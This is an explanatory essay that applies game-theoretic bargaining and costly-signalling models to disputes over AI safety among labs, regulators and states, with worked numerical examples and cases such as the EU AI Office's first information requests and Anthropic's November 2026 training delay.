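# Signalling red lines and settling AI safety disputes under time pressure and unequal information

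## Why disputes escalate when both sides would gain from settling

Disputes over AI safety concern what an AI system may do, who may release it and on what terms, and who gets to decide. The parties include labs that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and regulators with legal power over them, such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the European Union's AI Act. Governments also take part as customers and to protect national security. Disputes also arise between rival labs and between rival states. When a dispute goes badly, it ends in lawsuits, cancelled contracts or withdrawn products, which usually harm both sides.

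The parties deal with one another largely through messages. A red line is a limit that the speaker says will bring a specified response if crossed. An assurance is a promise not to impose the penalty on a party that complies. The parties also rely on ultimatums, accusations and face-saving offers, and all of these messages occur in routine AI regulation.

An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline and a penalty for refusal. In late August 2026 the EU AI Office used its new enforcement powers for the first time, writing to companies that make general-purpose AI models to ask how they were complying with the AI Act. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Each request must set a date for the reply and warn of fines for a false or incomplete one, according to Mondaq's *The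 European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies can also be fined for not replying. On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors sent letters asking AI companies for safeguards against gun violence. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* mentions no deadline or penalty, so these letters look like a request rather than an ultimatum.

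In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of ChatGPT and failing to protect children. No court had established these allegations when Geo News published *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

A face-saving offer lets a party give way without appearing beaten. The AI Act provides for one. *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

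With exits like that available, it is not obvious why anyone ends up in open conflict.

### The settlement range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the same puzzle about states. War destroys things. Whatever terms end a war, both sides would have done better to accept those terms at the start and skip the fighting. It is no answer that each side expected to gain from fighting, because a deal could have given each side more. Fearon's model makes this exact:

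1. Two parties, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. A is the demander. If they settle, A gets a share x and B keeps 1 − x.
2. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them cA and cB.
3. A therefore expects p − cA from conflict, and prefers any deal in which x is larger than that.
4. B expects 1 − p − cB from conflict. It prefers a deal whenever 1 − x is larger than that, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB.

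Both sides do better under any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB than in open conflict. These splits make up the settlement range, which Fearon calls the "bargaining range". The range is cA + cB wide, so it exists whenever conflict costs anything.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p = 0.5, and regardless of who wins, A loses cA = 0.1 and B loses cB = 0.25. Conflict is then worth 0.4 to A and 0.25 to B, so it destroys 0.35 of the value. Both sides gain from any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.75. If A gets 0.6, A is better off by 0.2 and B by 0.15 than if they had fought.

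In an AI dispute, "fighting" means a lawsuit, a blacklisting or a forced withdrawal from the market, and p is the chance that the demander eventually gets its way. Fearon measures costs relative to what each side has at stake, so a party that cares a great deal about the issue has a small c even if it stands to lose a lot of money. This is how the model accounts for resolve, which is how much cost a party will bear rather than give way. A more resolute B, with a cost of 0.05, would concede no more than 0.55.

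After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) thought Anthropic could lose tens of billions of dollars in contracts, and that rival models might need months to come close to Anthropic's in warfare. When both sides stand to lose this much, there ought to be a wide range of settlements that both would prefer to a continued dispute.

A wide range has a drawback, though. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's cost, it will ask for 0.75, and B will barely accept. If B could convince A that it was the more resolute type, A would have to settle for 0.55. Both sides want to settle somewhere in the range, but they have opposite interests about where, and this conflict makes honest talk harder.

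### Private information and the motive to misrepresent it

Private information is something relevant to the dispute, such as evidence about the odds, that only one party knows. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.3. A will then take no less than 0.7 and B will give no more than 0.55, so they cannot agree on a deal. With these costs, no deal is acceptable to both sides once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 0.35. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russian view by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plan would have spoiled the plan.

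Private information can also concern resolve, so conflict can follow even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A cannot tell whether B's cost of conflict is 0.25 or 0.05, and thinks the two equally likely. Either kind of B would accept a demand of 0.55. Only the less resolute B, whose cost is 0.25, would accept a demand of 0.75. The more resolute B would fight, leaving A with 0.4. Demanding 0.75 is therefore worth 0.575 to A on average, slightly more than the certain 0.55. A sensible A demands 0.75 and runs a 50 percent risk of conflict. If conflict follows, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.45, when an even split would have given each 0.5.

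A can't learn whether B is resolute by asking, because B would claim to be resolute either way. Such a claim is cheap talk, a message that carries no direct penalty for the sender whether true or false, and Fearon proves that in this kind of game A's best demand is the same whatever B announces. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A costly signal, an act whose burden a sincere sender will accept and a bluffer will not, can be convincing when words are not, though sending one may raise the risk of a fight.

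AI labs have the same credibility problem when they talk about danger. A lab usually knows more than any outsider about what its unreleased models can do, and it has reasons to slant what it reports. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies' warnings looked like an attempt to win public favor and the power to set the terms of their own safety rules, though the warnings could still be accurate. A lab facing a recall has the opposite motive, to play a danger down. A regulator who knows about both motives will discount both alarming and reassuring statements, even when they are true. More capable AI may not help much, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), since these failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

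In the example above, the outcome depends on which B A faces, and A cannot know this. Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that such uncertainty limits how well the theory can explain any particular conflict. Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining a single war comes close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon himself doubted how much hidden military strength could explain. If it mattered as much as the theory suggests, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning that way in a crisis, although leaders routinely revise their views of an opponent's resolve. Overconfidence may explain some of the conflict that the model attributes to secrets.

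### Commitment problems

Learning more about the other side does not always make peace more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, so missing information alone cannot explain the war.

Powell's explanation, and Fearon's other main one, is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both parties know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both countries wanted to avoid the war that followed, but Finland had no way to stop the Soviet Union from demanding more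 once Finland had made a small concession.

Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists, is a domestic example. It had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its service before it went bankrupt and began to sell its assets. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were not compulsory and that a future buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Even if the old management had made the promise sincerely, that would not bind a new owner.

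The stakes are larger between states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if the United States were certain to pull far ahead in AI, it would struggle to convince its rivals beforehand that it would never use its lead to threaten their survival.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's remaining explanation is that the stake may be indivisible, meaning the parties cannot split it in any way that falls within the settlement range. If A must get everything or nothing, x can only be 1 or 0, and both lie outside the range of 0.4 to 0.75.

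The release of a model can look like this, since a lab either releases it or doesn't. In practice there are many options in between, such as the extra safeguards, restricted availability and withdrawal listed in Article 93. The final say over how an army uses a model is a harder case, because only one side can have it. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to rule out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that no company would dictate terms on operational decisions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported.

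Fearon found indivisible stakes a less compelling explanation than the others. Parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another issue or take turns. When they don't, the obstacle is often political, as in 1870, when nobody proposed that two princes alternate on the Spanish throne. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two parties who cannot split something could draw lots for it, using the same odds that conflict would give them. With p = 0.5, each side would expect 0.5 from the draw, compared with 0.4 and 0.25 from conflict. But this only works if the loser abides by the draw, as the loser of a binding arbitration must.

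When a stake seems indivisible, Powell's argument suggests looking at whether the two sides can enforce a compromise, even though no defense ministry would decide the use of its software by coin toss. Anthropic complained that the wording of the Pentagon's last offer would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will". If that reading was right, the two sides had wording for a compromise but no way to enforce it.

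### Where firms differ from states

This theory is about states, but most AI disputes involve at least one company. The part about private information applies to companies with little change. Fearon notes that it is "exactly parallel" to work on lawsuits, where two parties who would both save money by settling go to trial because each knows things about its own case that the other does not.

Commitment problems change more when the parties are firms rather than states. They are severe between states because no higher authority can enforce a deal, so Finland had no court to turn to. Firms have courts and contracts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that commitment problems would cripple commerce without such institutions, and credit cards and consumer protection law exist partly to ease them. The attorneys general could ask a judge to bind Character.AI's buyer to age checks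 and limits on minors' use, which UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections* lists among their demands.

Courts protect a company less well when the other party is a government citing national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, one US procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts without notice or an opportunity to respond, and with very limited court review. A company in that position is more like a weak state facing a strong one than like a party to a lawsuit.

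Unlike a state facing a rival, a regulator has the legal power to make the other side reveal what it knows. The AI Office can demand a lab's documents and have experts evaluate its models, including their source code. It also runs an anonymous channel through which a lab's engineers can report what they have seen (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). On paper, these tools directly address the private information problem. I would not rely too heavily on them yet because the office has so few people. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

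Staff are the other big difference, because Fearon treats each side as a single actor, while a lab depends on people who can leave. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it recruit leading researchers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced internal pressure to stand firm against the Pentagon, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*. Google had earlier declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after many employees protested. In the model, staff who would quit over a concession lower B's cost of conflict relative to giving way. If that cost falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the top of the settlement range drops from 0.75 to 0.65, and a demander who overlooks the staff will ask for too much.

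Disputes between rival states over AI have none of these protections, and a lab can be drawn into one without choosing to. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

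## What makes a threat believable

A regulator that is bluffing can send a lab the same letter as one that is ready to pull a model off the market, so the lab can't tell from the letter alone whether the threat is real.

Cheap talk is sometimes believable. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists a common interest among the reasons to believe someone who is trying to change your mind. If two labs both want to keep the same thieves out, each can believe the other's warnings, because neither gains from a false alarm. Threats are harder to believe, because the sender gains whenever the target believes the threat, whether or not it is true.

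### Four kinds of costly signal

The economist Michael Spence found a way around the problem in 1973, in a model of the job market. Employers in the model can't see how productive an applicant is, but productive people find studying easier. Some amount of schooling is therefore worth the effort only for them, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability. Spence assumed that schooling did nothing for productivity, as Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, so the degree is useful only as evidence of ability.

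*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied this logic to crisis diplomacy and distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which uses up money whatever happens next. A leader can also tie hands by making a public threat that will bring punishment at home, called an audience cost, if the leader doesn't follow through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying one's own hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American promises to fight abroad believable.

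A made-up example shows how a sunk cost can separate sincere senders from bluffers. Suppose a sincere sender values winning at 10, a bluffer values it at 4, and the target gives way to anyone who sends the signal. If the signal has a sunk cost of 6, the sincere sender gains 4 and the bluffer would lose 2, so only the sincere sender signals. Any cost between 4 and 10 has the same effect. Below 4 both signal, and above 10 neither does. If the target sometimes challenged even those who had signalled, the bluffer would drop out at a slightly lower cost.

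A sender that ties its hands incurs a penalty only if it later backs down. Suppose the target challenges one threat in five. A bluffer gains 4 each time it goes unchallenged, which averages 3.2 per threat, and incurs the penalty one time in five. Bluffing stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 16, because a fifth of it is then more than 3.2.

A bluffer who is challenged can avoid the penalty by carrying out the threat. If it would lose only 10 by doing so, it will choose that over a penalty of 17. Its average loss is then 2 per threat, so the bluff is still profitable. To deter bluffing, the bluffer must therefore also stand to lose more than 16 by carrying out the threat.

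The penalty needed to make a threat believable depends on how often the threat is tested. A penalty above 4 is enough if the target challenges half of all threats, but it has to be above 36 if the target challenges only one in ten. A threat or promise that outsiders almost never check therefore needs a very large penalty.

Tying hands suits a sincere sender better than sinking costs, because a sender that does what it said incurs no penalty. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, but they also run a greater risk of war. Someone who would have backed down rather than lose 12 by fighting will now fight to avoid a penalty of 17. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon did not explain why real leaders sometimes seem to.

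Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in two ways. A sunk cost comes immediately and doesn't depend on what the sender does later, while the cost of tied hands comes later and does depend on it. That leaves two combinations Fearon had not considered, which Quek calls installment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
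| Sunk cost | Now | Nothing: it is lost whatever happens | Building a military base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later | Due only if the sender backs down | A public vow to fight |
| Installment cost | Later | Nothing: it falls due whatever happens | Staffing and guarding the base for years |
| Reducible cost | Now | Offset if the sender carries out the threat | Moving families out of a likely war zone |

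Reducible costs may explain why some fairly cheap gestures impress people. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo naval base. This would make a war less painful, though no easier to win, and a government that expected to fight would value that protection more than one that was bluffing. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this and two other alarming reports just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

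A sender that signals through installment costs can stop paying them, so it may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes the payments will continue.

Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for every kind. A cost of 2 did so only when X would recover it by carrying out the threat. If that result holds up, a small cost makes a threat more believable only if it also makes the threat easier to carry out.

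These were members of the public judging imaginary countries, but leaders may read signals in much the same way. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) put similar questions to current and former members of Israel's parliament, who responded to costly signals much as ordinary citizens did. A more serious worry is that people can find a threat more credible and still not act on it. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants made the decisions themselves. Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

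### Whether anyone pays audience costs

Tying one's hands makes a threat believable only if somebody will punish the person who made it for backing down. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) tested whether the public does this, using a survey of about 1,100 American adults. They read about a country that invades its neighbor. In one version, the US president says that America will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders out, then does nothing when they carry on. The invasion succeeds in both versions. Among those who read the first version, 33 percent disapproved of the president, compared with 49 percent among those who read about the empty threat. This penalty of 16 percentage points grew when the president had taken larger military steps before backing down.

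Tomz's 16 points may not all be a penalty for backing down, since some people may dislike a president for threatening war in the first place. Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions and found both. Sincere senders and bluffers both face disapproval for making a threat, so that disapproval gives neither a reason to follow through. Tomz's figure therefore probably overstates the penalty for backing down.

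Leaders can also avoid some of the penalty by explaining why they backed down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, ran a survey experiment in which some presidents justified their retreat by pointing to new information. Respondents punished those presidents less than ones who gave no such reason, while the president's party made little difference. An AI lab can easily give the same excuse. If it has promised to hold back a dangerous model, it can later announce that further tests showed the model to be safer than it had feared. Sometimes that will be true, but outsiders who can't see the tests have no way to tell, so a lab's public promise may constrain it only weakly.

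Historians and political scientists have found little evidence of audience costs in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any in crises after 1945. Leaders mostly avoided clear commitments because they thought them imprudent. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the president's earlier words, and they cared about national honor even when nobody had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents also didn't see the domestic politics of democracies the way the theory requires. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied a dozen great power crises and, in a passage quoted by Quek, found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

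Defenders of the theory have a good reply to part of this criticism. Kenneth Schultz had already argued in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that the historical record tends to hide the penalty. A leader who expects severe punishment for backing down won't back down, or won't make the threat at all, so historians can study only the retreats that leaders expected to survive. An experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter decides whether the imaginary president retreats.

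But Schultz's argument answers only part of the objection. If audience costs made threats credible, threatened governments should have noticed that the other leader could no longer back down, and acted differently as a result. Trachtenberg looked for this too and found little sign of it. So there is decent evidence that voters punish empty threats, at least in surveys, but much weaker evidence that opponents give way because of it. The second effect is the one that matters to a lab or regulator hoping to win a dispute by going public.

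### Private threats, and when public ones trap the speaker

Threats don't need an audience to be believable, since diplomats also get results in private. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) reviews several explanations of why private diplomacy works.

Anne Sartori argues that reputation makes threats believable. If a government makes an empty threat, others will ignore its next warning, even a true one. It therefore has a reason to save its threats for issues on which it would really act, whether or not voters hear about them. In the numerical example, a bluffer that values its credibility in later disputes at more than 16 has as much to lose as one facing the public penalty. This explanation should fit labs and regulators well, because they deal with each other constantly, but it fits an official who expects to leave office next year much less well.

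Shuhei Kurizaki looks at the target instead. A public threat can stir up the target's supporters and make it humiliating to comply, and a private one avoids this. Public threats can even rule out a settlement. Take again the dispute over something worth 1, in which A would accept any share above 0.4 and B would concede any share below 0.75. Suppose A announces publicly that it will take no less than 0.6, and would lose 0.2 in standing if it then took less. Any share below 0.6 would now be worth less than 0.4 to A, so A's minimum rises to 0.6. Suppose also that B would lose 0.2 in standing with its staff and customers by giving in to a public threat. B will now concede no more than 0.55. No share is acceptable to both parties any longer, although neither has changed its mind about the thing in dispute.

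By making its threat public, A has trapped itself as well as B. If the demand were private and A had overestimated how much B would concede, A could lower it and lose only some credibility with B. Amodei's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms risked trapping him in this way, since his own staff were watching. Public threats are safest when the speaker already knows roughly what the target can accept, which is rare early in a dispute.

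A private demand can also reveal how much a party wants something because, as Trager has argued, asking for a lot often means losing the chance of a smaller concession. Suppose a regulator could privately ask a lab for extra safeguards, which it values at 4 and has a 90 percent chance of getting, or for a full recall, which it has a 50 percent chance of getting. If the lab refuses, the regulator gets nothing. Asking for the safeguards is worth 3.6 on average. A regulator that values a recall at 5 would expect only 2.5 from demanding one, so it asks for the safeguards. A regulator that values a recall at 10 would expect 5, so it demands the recall. The lab can therefore infer from a recall demand that the regulator values a recall highly, even though the regulator has spent nothing on a signal and said nothing in public.

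A threat can also hurt the side that makes it if the target has time to prepare. States that receive a threat may arm or look for allies, and Trager counts this among the things that make private threats informative. A threatened company might hire lawyers or find other customers. A government that depends on a lab's model would be foolish to prompt such preparations over an issue it didn't care about.

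### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI using the same four kinds of signal. A developer or government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models. Building large test facilities is a sunk cost. Continuously verifying AI systems, or accounting for how data centers use their chips, is an installment cost. Investing in models that people can interpret is a reducible cost, since a developer that really wants to understand its systems gets some of the value back.

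The report's best-known comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card, a long account of the risks and testing of its model GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Imbrie and colleagues thought Anthropic's delay was the more convincing signal because the company had given up an early lead in the market. They also thought the launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to hurry and overshadowed the system card. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained that the report criticized OpenAI while praising a competitor.

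The judgment is reasonable by the theory's standards, but few outsiders knew about Claude while Anthropic was holding it back, so the delay could hardly have influenced rivals when it might have slowed them down. The delay was also meant to reassure competitors by showing restraint, rather than to frighten them by showing resolve. Both kinds of signal, though, must require a sacrifice that sincere senders will make and insincere ones won't.

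### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

A more public test came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei published a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In it, he said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

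*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) openly presents the delay as a signal, describing it and other voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in the laws that Amodei wants the United States to pass for all frontier developers. The bluffer to worry about would be a lab that does not intend to slow down but wants the public's trust, or rules that hold its competitors back.

The delay required staff and computing resources as well as time. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens moved earlier, and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it if it lost the full six weeks.

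It probably did not lose the full six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some of it, as Amodei acknowledged in a note reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that when the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the model still suggests that more than nine-tenths of the 42 days will be made up.

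This estimate measures how much the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI, not how much Anthropic lost. A lab could lose a lot of sales through a delay that barely affected the wider pace of research. Still, the estimate is small because research continued, and continued research also protects Anthropic's position, so the slowdown and Anthropic's losses are likely to be correlated to some extent.

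Some of the sacrifice also served Anthropic's own interests. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the filing for its stock market listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the stated reason was to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its intellectual property from theft. A company that cared only about profit would want to protect those too, so better security does little to distinguish a sincere lab from a bluffer.

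Investors did not visibly punish the company either. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence of approval, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and anyone who had read the filing already knew about the delay. But if an announcement costs a company nothing on the stock market and wins some goodwill elsewhere, a company that was bluffing would willingly make it.

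Verification is also a problem. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that nobody outside will see when training begins. In the earlier example, deterring a bluffer took a penalty of 16 when the target tested one threat in five. If outsiders would detect only one false claim in twenty, the penalty would have to be 76.

The filing is better evidence than the essay because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, accepts on that basis that Anthropic moved something. The filing also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Anthropic thus tied its hands most firmly in a document that presented the delay as a business risk. The filing established a delay of more than a month, but not the exact dates or the later promise to extend it.

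Outside evaluators could close part of the information gap. With enough access, they could confirm when a training run started. Anthropic has begun to let some evaluators work inside the company, and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access so far falls short of the employee-like access Anthropic promised. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

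If OpenAI accepts that the delay was real, it could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will give up a few weeks on one training run when it feels able to, but not that Anthropic would do the same after falling behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own, but will otherwise pace itself only under rules that apply across the industry. If that reading is right, the delay gives a rival little reason to slow down first.

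A lab's reputation might make its threat believable when a single delay leaves doubt. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In one example, which Tech Trenches takes from a post of his, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That was a much larger sacrifice than six weeks of pretraining. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has accepted near-term losses on some occasions but not others, and a rival looking for reasons to keep going will remember the times Anthropic did not.

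China is harder to convince. Lifland and colleagues would like American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. That would be a far bigger sacrifice than Anthropic's delay, and so harder to dismiss. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. It argues that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead. That makes a slowdown both easier for the United States to accept and less convincing as a signal, because Beijing could see it as a precaution that gives up nothing important.

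Another of Anthropic's November commitments may turn out to be the better signal. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making models more capable, so it gives up time again with every model. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

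Those figures depend on Anthropic keeping the rule, which it so far calls an experiment. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches sees the same defect in the training delay, because only Anthropic can say when it is satisfied and the delay can end.

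## Drawing a red line that both sides can check

A good red line, unlike Anthropic's training delay, lets each side check for itself whether the other has kept its word. To allow this, the line must be drawn at a conspicuous point, and both sides must be able to see when it is crossed. The side drawing the line must also say how it will respond to a crossing, and should choose a response it will still want to carry out when the time comes.

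In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people how they would meet someone in New York City with no time or place set and no way to contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose noon because they expected others to pick it, even though it is no better for a meeting than 11:40. Schelling called such a conspicuous choice a focal point.

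Limits between enemies work in much the same way. Armies in Europe largely refrained from using poison gas on each other in the Second World War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that enemies can keep to "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have required them to agree how much, where and against whom.

### Syria, and the case for vagueness

In August 2012 President Obama said that the United States' red line in Syria's civil war would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". Chemical weapons stand out as a category, but "a whole bunch" left unclear how much movement or use would cross the line. Obama said that crossing it would change his calculus, but he did not say what he would do.

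In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in several small attacks, killing 100 to 150 people, and increased military support for the rebels. On August 21, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to authorize them, and Congress looked likely to refuse. Before it could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and Obama called off the strikes.

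People still disagree about whether the line failed. Leon Panetta, Obama's former defense secretary, thought a president who draws such a line puts American credibility at risk if he doesn't enforce it. Obama told The Atlantic in 2016 that he was proud of having held back, and his defenders argue that the threat removed weapons that air strikes would have left in place. Critics can point to another sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, as a sign that Syria had not given up everything. The line clearly failed as a deterrent, because Syria used the weapons repeatedly. It worked better as a way to get a settlement, though with some luck, since Obama might soon have lost the vote his threat depended on.

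Obama was vague for a reason. A speaker who draws a vague line can let a minor crossing pass without visibly backing down, whereas with a precise line the target knows exactly how far it can safely go. But vagueness deters the target only if the penalty is heavy. Suppose a lab can push some risky activity to any level up to 8, and its gain equals the level it reaches. Crossing the regulator's line brings a penalty of 3. If the line is at 6, the lab stops there and gains 6, because going to 8 would leave it with only 5.

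Suppose the regulator says only that the line is somewhere between 4 and 8, and the lab thinks every point in that range is equally likely. Stopping at 4 is safe and worth 4. Going to 8 is certain to cross the line but is still worth 5 after the penalty, so the lab goes to 8. With a penalty of 6, going to 8 would be worth only 2, and the lab would stop at 4, well short of where it would have stopped if the line were precise.

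The example assumes that the penalty is certain, but a vague line makes it less certain. A speaker who never said where the line was can decide that nobody has crossed it. Syria's small attacks in early 2013 brought a mild response, and a far larger attack followed.

### How small steps wear a line down

A target can also cross a line a little at a time, which Schelling called salami tactics. Suppose enforcing a line would harm the defender by 10 units and each small violation harms it by 2. No single violation justifies enforcement, yet six of them do 12 units of harm, more than enforcement would have done.

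A defender that knew that all six steps were coming would enforce at the first, provided that enforcement ended the whole series. It would lose 10 by enforcing but prevent harm of 12. At the second step it would break even, and from the third step on the remaining harm is 8 or less, so enforcing would lose more than it prevented. But the defender knows least about what is coming at the first step. If it thinks the other five steps will follow with probability q, and that otherwise none will, enforcement prevents harm of 2 + 10q on average. That exceeds 10 only if q is above 0.8, so a target that can pass off its first step as an accident will usually avoid enforcement.

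One remedy is for the defender to announce which violation will trigger a response. If it promises to respond to the third, it will then lose 10 by responding and prevent harm of 8, so the promise is believable if breaking it would damage the defender's reputation by more than 2. Another remedy is to find a response that hurts the defender less. If the defender loses 1 by imposing a penalty that prevents harm of 2, the penalty is worth imposing every time, which is a good reason for a regulator to have modest fines available as well as the power to ban a product.

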